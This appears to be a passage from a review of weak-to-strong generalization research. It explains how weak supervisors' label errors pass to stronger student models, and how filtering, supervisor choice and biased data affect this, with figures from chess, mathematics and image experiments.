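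Here are three invented supervisors for a student that can represent the truth exactly. All figures are squared errors.

| Supervisor | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisor's total error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

C is the most accurate supervisor, but A produces the best student. A and B are equally accurate, but B's student has four times the error of A's student.

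If the student can't represent the truth exactly, it also has some unavoidable error. When that error is 2, A's student has an error of 3 and B's has an error of 6, which is higher than B's own. Li and Cai give an example with the same figures, in which supervisors with an average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

CAPA can't show which errors a student will inherit, because a student may be able to represent an error that it would never make on its own. A supervisor whose errors are very different from the student's could still be a bad one if those errors follow a simple pattern that the student easily learns.

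Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. The last column of the table gives this difference. They tried the rule on one of the molecule sets with eight supervisors of different sizes, and it picked the best student. The students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the calculated differences, which ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, so the rule is better at ranking students than at predicting their errors.

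The rule requires knowing the supervisor's error, and therefore some true labels. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't replace these labels. Their example has two supervisors, each with a student trained on its labels. Each model's predictions are the same in two situations, which differ only in the true labels. The first student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. For the second student, the situations are swapped. Comparing the models' outputs therefore can't show which situation is real, much as Gorbett and colleagues found that comparing judges' verdicts can't expose every shared error.

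A modest number of true labels may be enough to choose among supervisors, though. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, but not on how complex the student's representation is. These proofs apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, for instance when training adjusts only the last layer. They don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

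### Learning which labels to trust

A developer who can't find a better supervisor can still discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether a label is right. They then trained students only on the labels with the highest scores. For general knowledge and mathematics, they trained the network on one test and applied it to others with the same answer format.

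The recovery score is the student's improvement from training on weak labels, as a percentage of its improvement from training on the same number of true labels. On five multiple-choice tests, filtered weak labels recovered 93% to 114% of that improvement, depending on the models, compared with 12% to 91% for randomly chosen weak labels. In mathematics, recovery was 89% to 93% with the filter and 73% to 85% without it.

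Another experiment kept only the labels on which two weak supervisors agreed. This helped all three students from the OLMo 2 family, but for the three largest Qwen3 students it was worse than choosing labels at random. With the 14-billion-parameter student, training on agreed labels recovered 75%, while training on randomly chosen labels recovered 87%. Two weak supervisors may agree because they share an error or because an item is too easy to teach a strong student much, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

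### Does filtering remove the hard items?

Filtering out wrong labels favours easy items even when the filter is perfect. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 items in a two-way task, getting 95% of the 700 easy ones right and guessing on the 300 hard ones. Overall, 18.5% of its labels are wrong. A perfect filter would keep the 665 right labels on easy items and the 150 right labels on hard ones, so the share of hard items would fall from 30% to 18%. A real filter would do worse, because nothing inside the supervisor distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The filter would have to drop nearly all the hard items or keep them with half their labels wrong.

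Uzunoğlu and colleagues saw this shift in chess puzzles, which have published difficulty ratings. The filter chose easier puzzles than random selection did. To test whether that explained the filter's success, they drew a random sample with the same spread of difficulty as the filtered set but about as many wrong labels as an ordinary random sample. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles the students solved.

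| Student | Random weak labels | Random, same difficulty as filtered | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles explain most of the gain for the smallest student but none of it for the two largest, which did slightly worse when trained on easier puzzles with unfiltered labels. Their gain must come from something else about the selection, such as cleaner labels.

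Filtered weak labels beat true labels in three of the four rows, but the choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels. When the researchers put the true labels on the filtered puzzles, the largest student still solved 43.6%. The untrained students solved no puzzles in this set-up, which suggests that training on any labels partly taught them to give answers in the required form.

These averages also don't show how the students did on the hardest puzzles. The mathematics results are more reassuring. One supervisor solved only 4.3% of the final test's problems, which came from a hard high-school competition. Filtering the labels it gave to other problems raised a student's score on the test from 10.9% to 22.0%, close to the 22.9% the student reached with true labels.

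A strict filter can discard most of the data. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of true labels to choose a threshold that should keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and only 16.1% of the labels passed.

### Biased labels and biased data

Removing hard items sometimes improves performance on those same items. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image collections with a misleading pattern, such as water birds that nearly always appear against water. The exceptions, such as water birds on land, form the minority group. Bias can enter through the true labels used to train the supervisor, if they include few exceptions, and through the unlabelled images that the supervisor then labels for the student.

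Their theory, for a simplified numerical task, predicts that the student outperforms its supervisor if the two models' data have the same share of exceptions and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. When the two models represent the groups very differently, the error from this mismatch grows with the square of the difference in shares. If 10% of the supervisor's data are exceptions, a student set with 50% exceptions produces four times as much of this error as one with 30%.

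Experiments on four image collections mostly matched the theory. When the supervisor was biased, making the student's images more balanced reduced the gain, even though balanced data is the usual remedy for bias. A likely reason is that a biased supervisor mislabels many of the exceptions, so a set with more exceptions contains more wrong labels of the same kind.

Liu, Dong and Lei then retrained each student on the items where it was most confident, using a training objective that penalises disagreement with wrong labels less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the images were balanced, the confident items included a smaller share of the exceptions. Across both settings they tested, accuracy on the worst-served group still rose, by 21% in relative terms on the bird images and by 4% and 8% on two other collections. A student can do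 better on a group without its labels if most of them are wrong.

It may be better to keep some doubtful labels than to discard them all. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the steps of arguments about how switching off a gene affects a cell. They sorted the weak labels by whether the supervisors agreed on a step and whether they usually agreed on similar steps. Labels on which the supervisors disagreed, although they usually agreed on similar steps, were poor training material by themselves. But they improved results on a cell type absent from the training data when added to the most reliable labels. Adding labels that were doubtful by both measures sometimes helped too. The researchers suggest that a minority of these steps are hard rather than wrong.

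They also chose training examples so that all four kinds of label were about equally common. Trained on 100,000 examples chosen this way, the model scored about 64.5 out of 100, compared with 64.0 when trained on all 351,000. But the supervisors and the student all came from the Qwen3 family, so some of the agreement used to identify reliable labels may reflect shared errors. The supervisors also had the correct final answer to each question, which an overseer of an unsolved problem would not have.

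Discarding a weaker model's labels on hard items can keep the strong model from learning wrong answers, but it leaves those items without correct labels. If a developer can afford only a few expert labels, it seems sensible to get them for the items that the filter drops.

### When nobody can check the answers

These experiments used known answers both to set up their methods and to measure the results. Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors on true labels, Charikar and colleagues needed true labels to choose between students, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed them to train the filter. On a task that nobody can check, a developer would have to learn what to trust from easier tasks and assume that what they learned still applies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter carried over between tests with the same answer format but got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice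 questions to chess puzzles.

Burns and colleagues also point out that their student models' training data probably included many of the tasks in some form, for example in online forums, which makes the relevant knowledge easier to elicit. When people supervise a model more capable than themselves, its abilities beyond the human level would not appear in human text and may be harder to elicit with weak labels.

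The other difference is that the student in the experiments learns from a small model's errors rather than a person's. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one could probably predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. In Li and Cai's terms, human errors may fall largely within what the student can represent, and the student would then inherit them. A small model's errors may be harder to imitate, in which case the experiments would overstate how well a strong model would do when trained on human labels.

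People might also be better supervisors than small models, because human and model difficulty are only loosely related. People's wrong labels may therefore fall less often on items that the student also finds hard, so the student could correct more of them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Burns and colleagues suggest starting by having children of about eight label items for a strong model, since the mistakes would be human and adults would still know the right answers.
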